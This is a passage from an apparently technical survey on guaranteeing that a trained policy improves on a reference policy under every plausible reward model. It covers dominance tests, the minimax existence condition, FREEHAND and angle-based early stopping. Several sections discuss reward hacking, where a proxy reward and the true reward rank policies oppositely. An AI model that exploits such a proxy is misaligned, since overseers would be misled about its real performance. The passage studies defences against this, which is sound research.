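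*Robust stochastic dominance and its application to risk-averse optimization*, another extension also by Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, builds its constraints by applying measures of risk to valuations of the outcome. Many such measures equal the worst average over a set of probability distributions, so they would be useful if deployment prompts differed from test prompts.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) compares joint distributions by the probability that all the scores fall at or below given thresholds, one for each score. The new policy in the table fails this test because it scores below 0.5 under both models half the time, while the reference policy never does. But passing the test doesn't guarantee first-order dominance for sums either. Suppose the reference policy scores (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and the new one scores (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal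 probability. The new policy passes, yet its sum is always 1, while the reference policy's is 2 half the time.

### Testing dominance from samples

Developers see a sample of scores, from which they have to estimate F. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error at all thresholds at once. With n independent samples, the probability that the estimated curve is more than ε from the true one at any threshold is at most

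2e^(−2nε²)

Suppose developers draw 10,000 answers from each of two policies and score them all with five reward models. This gives ten curves. For 95% confidence in all of them together, each may have a 0.5% chance of error, so

ε = √(ln 400 / 20,000) ≈ 0.017

The calculation remains valid when the reward models' scores are correlated.

Comparing two curves doubles the uncertainty. Developers can establish that the new policy is no more likely than the old one to score at or below a threshold only if the observed gap there is at least 0.035. At very low thresholds, no improvement can produce such a gap. If 1% of the old policy's answers are dangerous, eliminating them all reduces the probability of a dangerous answer by only 0.01. Developers therefore can't certify exact dominance with this band. If the new policy looks at least as good at every threshold in the sample, they can conclude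 only that its true probability of scoring at or below any threshold exceeds the old policy's by at most 0.035. A rise in dangerous answers from 0.1% to 1% would be well within that margin.

More data narrows the band slowly, and a band of 0.001 would take about 3 million answers from each policy. It's more efficient to choose a few important thresholds in advance and test those separately. At a single threshold, if the share of bad answers rose from 0.1% to 1%, a sample of 10,000 would contain roughly 100 of them instead of 10, far more than chance would explain.

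Second-order dominance faces a similar limit. If scores lie within a 20-point range, an error of 0.017 in the curve can become an error of 0.35 points in the area beneath it. Dominance for every weighting requires an even wider band because the estimates must hold for infinitely many combined scores.

A test can instead measure how far a policy is from dominance. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) develops a statistic for "almost" dominance across several metrics at once and uses it to compare language models. The statistic accounts for how the metrics vary together, which separate tests miss. Its error estimates come from a central limit theorem and resampling, so they are large-sample approximations, whereas the band above holds at any sample size.

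### Dominance in language model training

In 2024, *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* used first-order dominance as a training signal. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Training pushes the distribution of this log-ratio for preferred answers above the one for rejected answers. This compares two groups of answers under one implicit reward, not a new policy with a baseline.

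Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do compare the trained policy with a reference policy. Their method uses one reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model that gives harmful answers higher scores. The earlier Safe RLHF method limits the average cost, which can hide a small number of very harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues instead seek a cost distribution that is lower at every percentile. If Q_π(q) is the cost at percentile q, their constraint is

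∫₀¹ max(Q_π₀(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The formula adds up the reductions in cost and ignores the increases, so satisfying it does not establish dominance. Chittepu and colleagues use κ = 10 in their experiments. With that value, a policy could reduce the cost by 12 at 95% of percentiles, raise it by 100 at the worst 5%, and still pass, because the reductions add up to 11.4, which is more than 10. They acknowledge that their guarantees need the increases to vanish, and say that these typically approach zero near the end of training.

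The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and several versions of the method that weight the percentiles differently. The cost model rated 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF, 92% with the version that weights all percentiles equally, and 97% with a version that counts only the highest costs. Because training used the same cost model, these figures can't reveal its errors.

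In a more independent check, GPT-4o-mini compared answers to harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark not used in training. The equally weighted version won 38% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 40%. One version that emphasizes high costs won 28% and lost 20%, with the rest tied. The results varied considerably across three training runs. They suggest the benefit came mainly from the extra weight on the worst answers, since the version closest to plain first-order dominance did no better than a limit on the average.

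No published method appears to impose dominance under several reward models when training a language model. Training with several learned rewards is common. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a family of methods that optimize one reward and constrain the others. Such constraints usually apply to average rewards.

The closest work comes from other areas of machine learning. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to dominate human demonstrations across a range of reward functions. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) compares the joint distribution of several rewards under a candidate policy with that under the current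 policy. Its algorithm aims for a policy whose joint distribution no other available policy can improve on by more than a small tolerance.

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this section's requirement. Several users rank a set of outputs, and the new policy must have at least as high an expected reward as the initial one under every reward function consistent with any one user's ranking. This is first-order dominance for each user, and it needs no numerical scores. The method moves probability from one output to another only when every user ranks the second at least as high as the first, so each move preserves dominance for every user. It then trains the policy towards the resulting probabilities.

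The experiment involved steering a simulated robot to a goal. Two users both preferred short routes, but one also wanted to avoid grey regions. A comparison method based on pairwise preferences raised the first user's reward by 1.80 standard deviations and lowered the second's by 0.22. The dominance method raised both users' rewards, by 0.62 and 0.44. To measure dominance, the researchers tried to match each of 100 new routes with a different original route that the user liked less. With the dominance method, they matched all the new routes for the first user and an average of 98.8% for the second, compared with 100% and 41% for the pairwise method. For a language model, the rankings could come from an ensemble of reward models instead of users.

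## When a policy that improves under every reward model exists

The reference policy always meets the expected-reward requirement, so designers need to know whether some other policy has a positive gain under every reward model. If none does, further training against the same reward models can't find one.

### Counting what a policy does

An occupancy measure describes a policy by how often it does each thing. For a language model that answers one prompt at a time, it is the joint probability of each prompt x and answer y:

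f(x, y) = p(x)·π(y | x)

The expected reward is the sum of r(x, y)·f(x, y) over all prompts and answers.

In a task with many steps, a state s is the situation the agent is in and an action a is what it does next. The occupancy measure then counts visits:

f_π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ·1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)]

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in s and takes a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. With γ = 0.9, a visit at step 2 counts as 0.81. The expected reward is also a sum, of r(s, a)·f_π(s, a), as Oh and Kim (2012) explain in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. Dividing f(s, a) by the total for all actions in s recovers the policy from the occupancy measure.

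Expected reward is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its expected reward lies halfway between theirs under every reward model. Such a policy always exists, because an agent can toss a coin at the start and follow one of the two policies throughout. Tossing a coin at every step has a different effect, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) illustrate with a hallway in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. An agent that chooses between "always go left" and "always go right" at the start reaches one end or the other, but an agent that chooses again at every step wanders. Similarly, a language model that mixed two policies word by word could begin with "yes" and then give reasons for "no".

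### The existence condition

Take finitely many reward models r₁ to r_K. A policy with a positive gain under every one of them exists exactly when the reference policy is optimal for no weighted average

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

One half of the proof shows that if a policy improves on the reference policy under every reward model in the set, it also does so under any weighted average of those models, so the reference policy isn't optimal for any such average.

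The other half uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. Imagine a game in which one player picks a policy π, the other picks the weights w, and the first player receives Σᵢ wᵢ·G_{rᵢ}(π). This payoff is linear in the occupancy measure and linear in the weights. Each player also chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, meaning that any mixture of two allowed choices is allowed. Under these conditions it makes no difference who moves first:

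max_π min_w Σᵢ wᵢ·G_{rᵢ}(π) = min_w max_π Σᵢ wᵢ·G_{rᵢ}(π)

On the left, the second player sees the policy and puts all the weight on the member with the smallest gain, so the left side is the best worst-case gain any policy can achieve. On the right, the first player sees the weights and picks the best policy for that weighted average. If the reference policy is not optimal for any weighted average, the first player can always beat it. The margin varies continuously with the weights, so it has a positive minimum over a closed and bounded set of weights. The left side must then be positive too, so some policy gains under every member.

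*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) applies the same step to regret. For a finite set of possible environments, the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the lowest achievable average regret under the least favourable probabilities of those environments.

The equation also limits how large the improvement can be. If no policy beats the reference by more than 0.3 points under the plain average of the members, none can beat it by more than 0.3 points under all of them. Any other weighted average also gives a limit, and the lowest of these limits is the largest improvement a policy can achieve under every member.

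Game theory has the same result in another form. An action is strictly dominated if some mixture of other actions does better whatever the opponent does. A belief is a probability distribution over the opponent's possible choices, and a best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, showed that an action is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any belief. Here, the reference policy is the action, the reward models are the opponent's choices and the weights are the belief. Battigalli (2025), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls the result the Wald–Pearce Lemma, because Abraham Wald found a related theorem in statistics in the 1940s. Pearce's version covers finite sets of actions, and *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends it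 to compact sets. The test therefore also works for a closed and bounded infinite set of rewards, with a probability distribution over the rewards in place of the weights.

The condition changes slightly if the policy only has to gain under at least one reward model and lose under none. In finite problems, such a policy exists exactly when the reference policy is not optimal for any weighted average of the models in which every weight is positive. Suppose that model 1 scores an old and a new answer equally, model 2 scores the new answer 2 points higher, and the reference policy always gives the old one. The reference policy is optimal when model 1 has all the weight, so no policy gains under both models. But it is not optimal when model 2 has any weight, and switching to the new answer gains 2 points under model 2 without lowering the score under model 1.

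### Three answers and two reward models

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy always gives b.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest score | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Neither a nor c alone improves on b under both models, but a policy that gives each half the time scores 5 under both, 1 point more than b. Any policy that gives a between 40% and 60% of the time, and c the rest, also improves on b under both models.

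The existence condition leads to the same conclusion. With weight w on model 1 and 1 − w on model 2, answer a scores 10w, b scores 4 and c scores 10(1 − w). The better of a and c always scores at least 5, so b is never optimal. The gap is smallest at w = ½, where it is 1 point, equal to the gain of the even mixture.

Training on the lowest score that any member gives to each answer misses this improvement. The lowest scores for a, b and c are 0, 4 and 0, so the best policy under them is to keep giving b. This method takes the minimum for each answer before averaging over answers, so it scores both a and c at 0, although no single reward model does. The requirement instead averages over answers first, under one reward model at a time.

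Now suppose b scores 6 under both models. With equal weights, b averages 6 and the other answers average 5, so the reference policy is optimal for that average. No policy can improve on it under both models, because scoring above 6 under both would require an average above 6.

But whichever model is correct, the even mixture gives half the users an answer worth 0 where they used to get one worth 4. The mixture fails second-order dominance because the average shortfall below 4 rises from zero to 2 under each model. A policy can achieve the same averages without randomness. If two equally common prompts both have the scores in the table, giving a to one and c to the other yields an average of 5 under each model, but all the loss falls on the users who sent one of the two prompts.

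### When reward models cancel out

Unlike a policy that always gives b, a language model's reference policy normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small. Such a policy is optimal for a weighted average of the members only if that average gives all answers to the same prompt the same score. Otherwise, moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one would raise the policy's expected score under that average. A strict improvement under every member therefore exists unless some weighted average scores all answers to each prompt equally.

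Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in an ensemble of real reward models, so some improvement nearly always exists, though it may be tiny. In the example with b at 6, a reference policy that gives b 98% of the time and a and c 1% each has an expected reward of 5.98 under both models. Always giving b raises this to 6, and no policy can do better under both. If a weighted average of the members varies by at most δ points among the answers to each prompt, no policy can gain more than δ under every member.

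The simplest case of cancellation is a reward and its negative. Any gain under r is an equal loss under −r, so no policy gains under both. Nor can a policy gain under both r and −m·r + c when m is positive. It may still gain under other reward models, though. Suppose one model adds a point per sentence, another subtracts a point per sentence, and a third scores accuracy. A new policy can be more accurate than the baseline while keeping the same average number of sentences, which meets the requirement if gains of zero are allowed.

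Reward models can also cancel out when no two of them are opposites. Suppose there are only three possible answers, and each of three models gives 1 point to a different answer and nothing to the other two. The models' average is then a third of a point for every answer. To improve under all three models, a policy would have to make all three answers more frequent, which is impossible.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, derives a related limit on what any policy can promise. He measures proportional regret, the share of the attainable reward that a policy loses:

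(best expected reward − policy's expected reward) / (best expected reward − worst expected reward)

This regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, and it does not change if the reward is shifted or positively rescaled. Replacing a reward with its negative turns a regret of p into 1 − p, so every policy has a regret of at least ½ under one of the two. Turner shows that this applies to any set that includes every way of assigning each state a reward between two limits, provided that the agent's choices make some difference. Such a set contains a rescaled negative of each of its rewards.

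The result shows that a plausible set must exclude some reward functions to be useful. Designers who admit every conceivable reward can keep the reference policy, but they have no grounds for changing it. Turner also bounds the agent's regret when people can correct it later. If they switch it to the best policy for the true reward after t steps, and until then it can always return to its starting state within k steps, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ. With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, that is about 14%. This guarantee no longer applies when the agent must make an irreversible choice early on.

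### When two reward models can never conflict

If two reward models ranked every pair of policies in the same order, checking one of them would be enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when this can happen. They call a pair of reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the functions rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, even if one function ranks two policies equally and the other does not.

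In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point per clean room, while the proxy, the reward used in its place, counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with no randomness, the two rewards never conflict. A proxy that counts only the attic conflicts with the true reward because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

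If policies can be random, even the two-room proxy can rank two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes all stochastic policies, two reward functions avoid conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. The same holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because the theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy close enough to it.

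For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues find that any reward function has a non-constant, unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. Expected reward changes at a constant rate along a line, so two non-constant rewards must rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order.

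It follows that unless two members of an ensemble rank all policies identically, neither can substitute for the other, because some change of policy will raise the expected reward under one and lower it under the other. A particular update may not have these opposite effects. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also note that a conflict matters less if training is unlikely to reach the policies involved.

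The requirement only compares one new policy with one reference policy, so it can be met even when the reward models conflict about other policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to a set that contains only the trained policy and the reference policy. On that set, a learned reward and the true reward are unhackable unless they strictly disagree about which of the two policies is better.

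### Adding reward models

Each new reward model adds a constraint and removes none, so enlarging the ensemble can never make more policies acceptable. The highest worst-case gain that any policy can achieve can only fall or stay the same. In the three-answer example with b at 4, adding a third model that scores b at 5 and the other answers at 3 rules out every improvement, because the reference policy is optimal under that model.

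If the baseline is already optimal under even one reward model in the set, no policy can improve on it under all of them, however large the gains under the others. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes an expert who takes a route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another. An alternative route is worth 90 under both. Switching to it would lose 10 points under the first reward and gain 20 under the second, so the alternative fails the requirement and the expert's route is kept. The same would happen if developers fully trained a reference policy on one reward model and then put that model in the ensemble.

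Adding a copy of a reward model to the ensemble, or a weighted sum of its models with non-negative weights, does not change which policies meet the requirement. If the ensemble's mean score were used instead, a duplicate would give that model's errors twice the influence.

Evidence that rules rewards out has the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart near a blue block and a yellow block, whose rewards it didn't know. They used max-min, without a baseline, over all rewards consistent with expert behaviour. With one expert, who had performed only with the blue block present, the agent avoided both blocks. They then added a second expert, who had performed near the yellow block, which was evidence that the block was harmless. The agent then moved over a wider range that extended further towards the yellow block's side.

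### Small updates

Training changes a policy in small steps, and a version of the existence condition applies to each step. Let gᵢ be the gradient of expected reward under member i, which points in the direction in parameter space that raises that reward fastest. A small step v changes the expected reward by about gᵢ·v. To a first approximation, some step raises expected reward under every member exactly when no weighted average of the gradients is zero. The proof is the same as before, with steps in place of policies.

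With two reward models, only a zero gradient or gradients in exactly opposite directions can prevent a joint improvement. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same geometry to find conflicts, where a step raises one reward and lowers the other. Such a step exists whenever the gradients point in different directions, and unless those directions are opposite, another step raises both rewards. Both kinds of step are therefore usually available from the same starting point.

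Even when a policy can improve under every reward model, the improvement may be slow. Among steps of a fixed length, the one that maximizes the smallest gain across the reward models follows the shortest weighted average of their gradients, and that gain is proportional to the average's length. Suppose two gradients have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.9. Their shortest average has length √0.05, or about 0.22, so each reward rises at about 22% of the rate it would if training followed that reward's gradient alone.

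These statements apply only to very small steps. A larger step can lower a reward that the gradient predicts will rise. And when a neural network represents the policy, a weighted average of the gradients can be zero even though a better policy exists further away, so the absence of a good small step doesn't prove that no improvement exists.

### Finding the policy

When the states and actions are few enough to list, a linear program finds the policy with the largest smallest gain. Huang and colleagues state such a program for max-min, and subtracting the baseline adapts it to the requirement. The unknowns are the occupancy measure f and the smallest gain t. The program maximizes t subject to

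Σ_{s,a} rᵢ(s, a)·f(s, a) − J_{rᵢ}(π₀) ≥ t for every member i

Σₐ f(s, a) = α(s) + γ·Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′)·f(s′, a′) for every state s

f(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. The second line requires visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. If the highest t is positive, f gives an improving policy. If it is zero, the solver's dual variables, which measure how much each constraint limits the result, provide weights for which the reference policy is optimal, and this proves that no strict improvement exists.

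A fixed baseline keeps the problem easy to solve. Minimax regret has no such baseline, and Oh and Kim note that computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Uncertainty about how the world responds can be harder still. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) explain in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that even evaluating one policy's worst case can then be NP-hard.

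A language model has far too many possible answers to list. Developers can instead play out the game from the existence proof:

1. Give every member the same weight.
2. Train a policy on the weighted average of the members' scores.
3. Measure the policy's gain under each member, and raise the weight of the members with the smallest gains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

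In the three-answer example with b at 4, equal weights leave a and c tied. Suppose training picks a, which gains 6 points under model 1 and loses 4 under model 2. Model 2's weight then goes up, and the next policy picks c, which loses 4 points under model 1 and gains 6 under model 2. Later rounds keep alternating between a and c. No single round produces a policy that improves under both models, but the mixture of the policies from all rounds gains about 1 point under each.

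A standard rule for step 3 multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the member's gain grows. Suppose the possible gains span a range of B points and each round finds the best policy for its weights. After T rounds, a well-tuned version of the rule brings the mixture's smallest gain to within

B·√(ln K / 2T)

of the highest possible value. For five members, this is about 9% of the range after 100 rounds and 0.9% after 10,000. Huang and colleagues used a different rule, because their infinite set of rewards would have needed far too many separate weights. Their error shrinks at the same rate, with the square root of the number of rounds.

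Training a language model 100 times would take a lot of compute, and serving a mixture means storing every policy and choosing one at random for each prompt. The usual KL penalty removes the need for a mixture because it gives each set of weights a single best policy, which changes smoothly with the weights. Suppose the reference policy gives b 98% of the time and a and c 1% each, b's score is 4 again, and β = 0.2. At equal weights, the best policy gives a and c about 38% each and b about 25%. It scores 4.75 under both models, compared with 4.02 for the reference policy. In general, if the weights converge to the solution of the penalized game, the final policy gains at least β·KL(π ‖ π₀) under every member, because it must do at least as well in that game as the reference policy, which has zero gain and zero penalty.

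In practice, training only approximates the best policy for each weighted average of the reward models. Developers can still easily confirm an improvement by drawing fresh answers from the final policy and estimating its gain under each reward model. Proving that no improvement exists is harder, because they would have to show that the reference policy is optimal for some weighted average. A training run that fails to beat the reference policy doesn't prove this, since it may have stopped too early.

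## Plausible sets of rewards and the guarantees they support

A large plausible set may rule out every improvement on the baseline, while a small one may leave out the true reward. Researchers have built these sets from lists of features, recorded preferences, or a limit on how wrong a single reward can be. The usual KL penalty also implies a set of rewards, but with a weaker guarantee.

### All weightings of known features

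Designers can often list what matters in a task without knowing how much each item matters. A driver, for instance, cares about speed, collisions and staying on the road. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had an agent learn such a task by watching an expert. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state:

r\*(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

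Let μᵢ(π) be the expected discounted total of feature i under policy π. The expert's policy π_E serves as the baseline, and the gain over it is

G_w(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ·[μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(π_E)]

Abbeel and Ng allow any feature weights, positive or negative, whose absolute values add up to at most one. If this set contains a weighting w, it also contains −w, so a policy that does no worse than the expert under both must do exactly as well under each. Some weightings put all the weight on a single feature, so the policy must match the expert's total for every feature. The agent can therefore only imitate the expert, except in behaviour that the features don't record.

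Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weighting under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, trains a policy for that weighting and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is at most ε. Some random mixture of the listed policies then has an expected reward within ε of the expert's under every weighting in the set. Syed and Schapire (2007) observe in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the agent therefore does almost as well as the expert but can't do much better.

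Syed and Schapire removed the negative weights. Designers must know the sign of each feature and write it so that more is better, and the weights, which are zero or positive, add up to one. The agent then plays the game from the existence proof, with features in place of reward models. The value of the game is

v\* = max_π minᵢ [μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(π_E)]

Copying the expert secures zero, so v\* is never negative. It is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature. With enough demonstrations, the policy that Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds has an expected reward of at least

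J(π_E) + v\* − ε

for the true weights, whatever they are. The algorithm is a version of the reweighting game described earlier, and the number of rounds it needs grows with ln k, against k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's. At least one policy in the final mixture must be as good as the mixture on its own, but which one depends on the unknown weights.

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert always drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched both the speed and the collision rate, while Syed and Schapire's matched the speed but had 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied this behavior, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per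 second, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the first result. The fast expert had the best possible speed and never left the road, so no policy could beat it on all three features. The value of the game was therefore zero, and copying the expert would have been an equally good solution. Collisions probably fell because the algorithm starts with equal weight on every feature, which gives the agent some reward for avoiding them.

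The improvement depends on knowing each feature's sign. Syed and Schapire suggest that designers who are unsure of a sign include both the feature and its negative. Including any pair of opposite rewards makes the value of the game zero, and here the agent has to keep the uncertain feature at the expert's level.

### All rewards that fit the recorded preferences

For language models, designers usually have comparisons between answers instead of a list of features with known signs. FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, builds the plausible set from such comparisons. Designers first choose a class of reward functions, such as all the functions that a certain neural network can represent. The algorithm then works in three steps:

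1. Fit the reward function r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. Keep every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to all the recorded choices, is within ζ of r̂'s.
3. Return the policy whose smallest gain over a reference distribution of behaviour, under the reward functions that remain, is largest.

The slack ζ controls the size of the set. At ζ = 2, a reward function is in the set if it makes the observed choices at least 14% as probable as r̂ does. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 prefer the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward function scores the second answer one point higher than the first, and the set contains reward functions that score it 0.56 to 1.46 points higher.

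This example also shows why the third step must subtract a reference value. More comparisons would let us estimate the lead more precisely, but if scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the second answer's score could still be anything from about 1 to 10. The lowest plausible score therefore depends mostly on the limits the designers chose. Subtracting the reference value leaves only differences between scores.

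Zhan and colleagues prove that, with a suitable ζ, the set contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ if the true reward belongs to the chosen class and annotators' choices follow the assumed preference model. When it does, the policy that FREEHAND returns is at least as good as the reference under the true reward. This holds even with few comparisons, but the set may then be so large that no policy beats the reference under every reward in it.

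A second guarantee compares the returned policy π̂ with any target policy π_T, such as the best one:

J(π_T) − J(π̂) ≤ κ·C·√(c·log(M/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of comparisons, M measures the complexity of the class of reward functions, and c is a constant. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons.

The coefficient C measures how much larger errors in the reward can be on the target policy's behaviour than on the behaviour that annotators compared. If the target policy is the reference, C is zero. If one answer in each compared pair was drawn from the reference, and the target gives each answer at most 100 times as often as the source of the other answer did, C is at most 10. If the target gives answers that never appear in the data, C may be infinite, and the bound then provides no guarantee.

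The factor κ reflects how little can be learned from a comparison when one answer is far better than the other, because annotators make nearly the same choice whether the gap is eight points or ten. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 22 if scores span 3 points and about 22,000 if they span 10. The number of comparisons needed grows with κ², so the wider range needs about a million times as many. This is a worst-case figure, and most pairs of answers would differ by less than the full range.

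Learning from comparisons of whole sequences of behaviour also requires broader data than learning from rewards observed at every step. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that, with step-by-step rewards, suitable methods only need data covering the individual states and actions the target policy visits. Zhan and colleagues prove that this isn't enough when people compare whole sequences. A policy that is twice as likely as the data source to take each of ten steps is 1,024 times as likely to produce the whole sequence. Even when the data cover every step well, the loss can stay above a fixed level however many comparisons annotators make. A language model could have the same problem if it combines familiar sentences into an argument unlike any that annotators saw.

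The third step is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict cut-off with a penalty on reward functions that fit the comparisons badly. When the agent doesn't know how the world will respond, they add a set of plausible models of the world and take the smallest gain over both sets. The guarantee then has an extra error term that depends on how well the data cover the target policy's states and actions.

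A small plausible set doesn't always make it easy to find a good policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove this in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, for agents that learn from recorded rewards instead of preferences. In their example, an agent first chooses between two routes. Both are worth about the same if the agent acts perfectly afterwards, but the data show how to earn the final reward on only one of them. The agent has only four candidate value functions (estimates of future reward), and none of them reveals which route that is.

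The agent's main clue is that the better-documented route gives slightly more reward at the start. If the difference is Δ, detecting it takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 for a difference of 0.01. The agent could instead wait until the same intermediate state appears twice in the data, but that takes many samples if there are many such states. Liu, Snyder and Wei therefore separate the error in estimating values from the difficulty of choosing one policy that does well under all the remaining candidates. The agent could still safely copy the policy that produced the data, but it couldn't be confident of doing much better.

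### All rewards within an angle of the proxy

Designers who have one proxy reward and a rough idea of its accuracy can build a set of plausible rewards around it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) write a reward as a vector with one entry for each state and action. They remove the part of the vector that can't affect which policy is better, then measure the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At 0° the two rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders. The plausible set is the cone of all rewards within an angle θ of the proxy.

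Suppose an update changes the occupancy measure from f_A to f_B, and let d = f_B − f_A. The gain under a reward r is the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

G_r = ‖d‖·‖r‖·cos(angle between d and r)

The gain is non-negative when this angle is at most 90°. If d makes an angle α with the proxy, the plausible reward that tilts furthest away from d makes an angle of α + θ with it. The update is therefore safe under every plausible reward exactly when α + θ ≤ 90°. Taking cosines gives

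cos α ≥ sin θ

Developers can calculate cos α without knowing the true reward, because it equals the gain in proxy reward divided by the product of ‖d‖ and the length of the proxy vector. Training stops at the first step for which cos α falls below sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues state the rule for θ up to 180°, but it is valid only up to 90°. At θ = 150°, for example, sin θ is 0.5, so the rule would allow a step straight along the proxy, even though that step would lower some rewards in the set.

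For θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so a safe step can point up to 60° away from the proxy. The step must then increase proxy reward by at least half the largest amount possible for a step of its size.

In a simple example, a prompt has three answers that the proxy scores 3, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. The fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to make the third answer rarer and the first two more common, especially the first. This step is safe because it points straight along the proxy. It continues until the policy gives the three answers 60%, 40% and 0% of the time. The only way to raise the proxy reward further is to replace the second answer with the first. For that step, cos α is about 0.33, below 0.5, so training stops.

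One plausible reward assigns the three answers scores of 2.4, 2.6 and 0, which makes the second answer better than the first even though this reward is only 23° from the proxy. If designers could justify θ = 15°, the threshold would be 0.26 and training would continue until the policy always gave the first answer.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule stops at the policy with the highest worst-case reward in that training run if the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement never rises during training, as with steepest ascent. They also derive an objective for searching among all policies, which is the component of the occupancy measure along the proxy minus tan θ times the size of the perpendicular component. Applying this objective to the change from the baseline maximizes the smallest gain over all rewards of a fixed length in the cone. Unlike a KL penalty, it does not penalize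 movement in the proxy's direction.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on small simulated tasks, such as grids, random environments and branching trees. They generated pairs of true and proxy rewards with various angles between them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without early stopping, but never fell when the rule was used.

This protection often came with a large loss of true reward. The average loss was about 10% in random environments, 20% in trees, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff to avoid. In random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%, but in every type of task at least one run lost nearly all of the true reward. In some other runs, the agent earned more true reward with early stopping than with full training. Losses tended to be smaller when θ was small. The rule stops training as soon as any plausible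 reward would fall, even though most of the others would usually keep rising.

The method would be hard to apply to a language model. Developers would have to estimate an occupancy measure over an enormous number of possible answers. They would also need an upper limit on the angle θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from the amount of training data or from expert judgments. If θ were calculated over all possible answers, it would depend mostly on text that no policy produces.

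### The set behind a KL penalty

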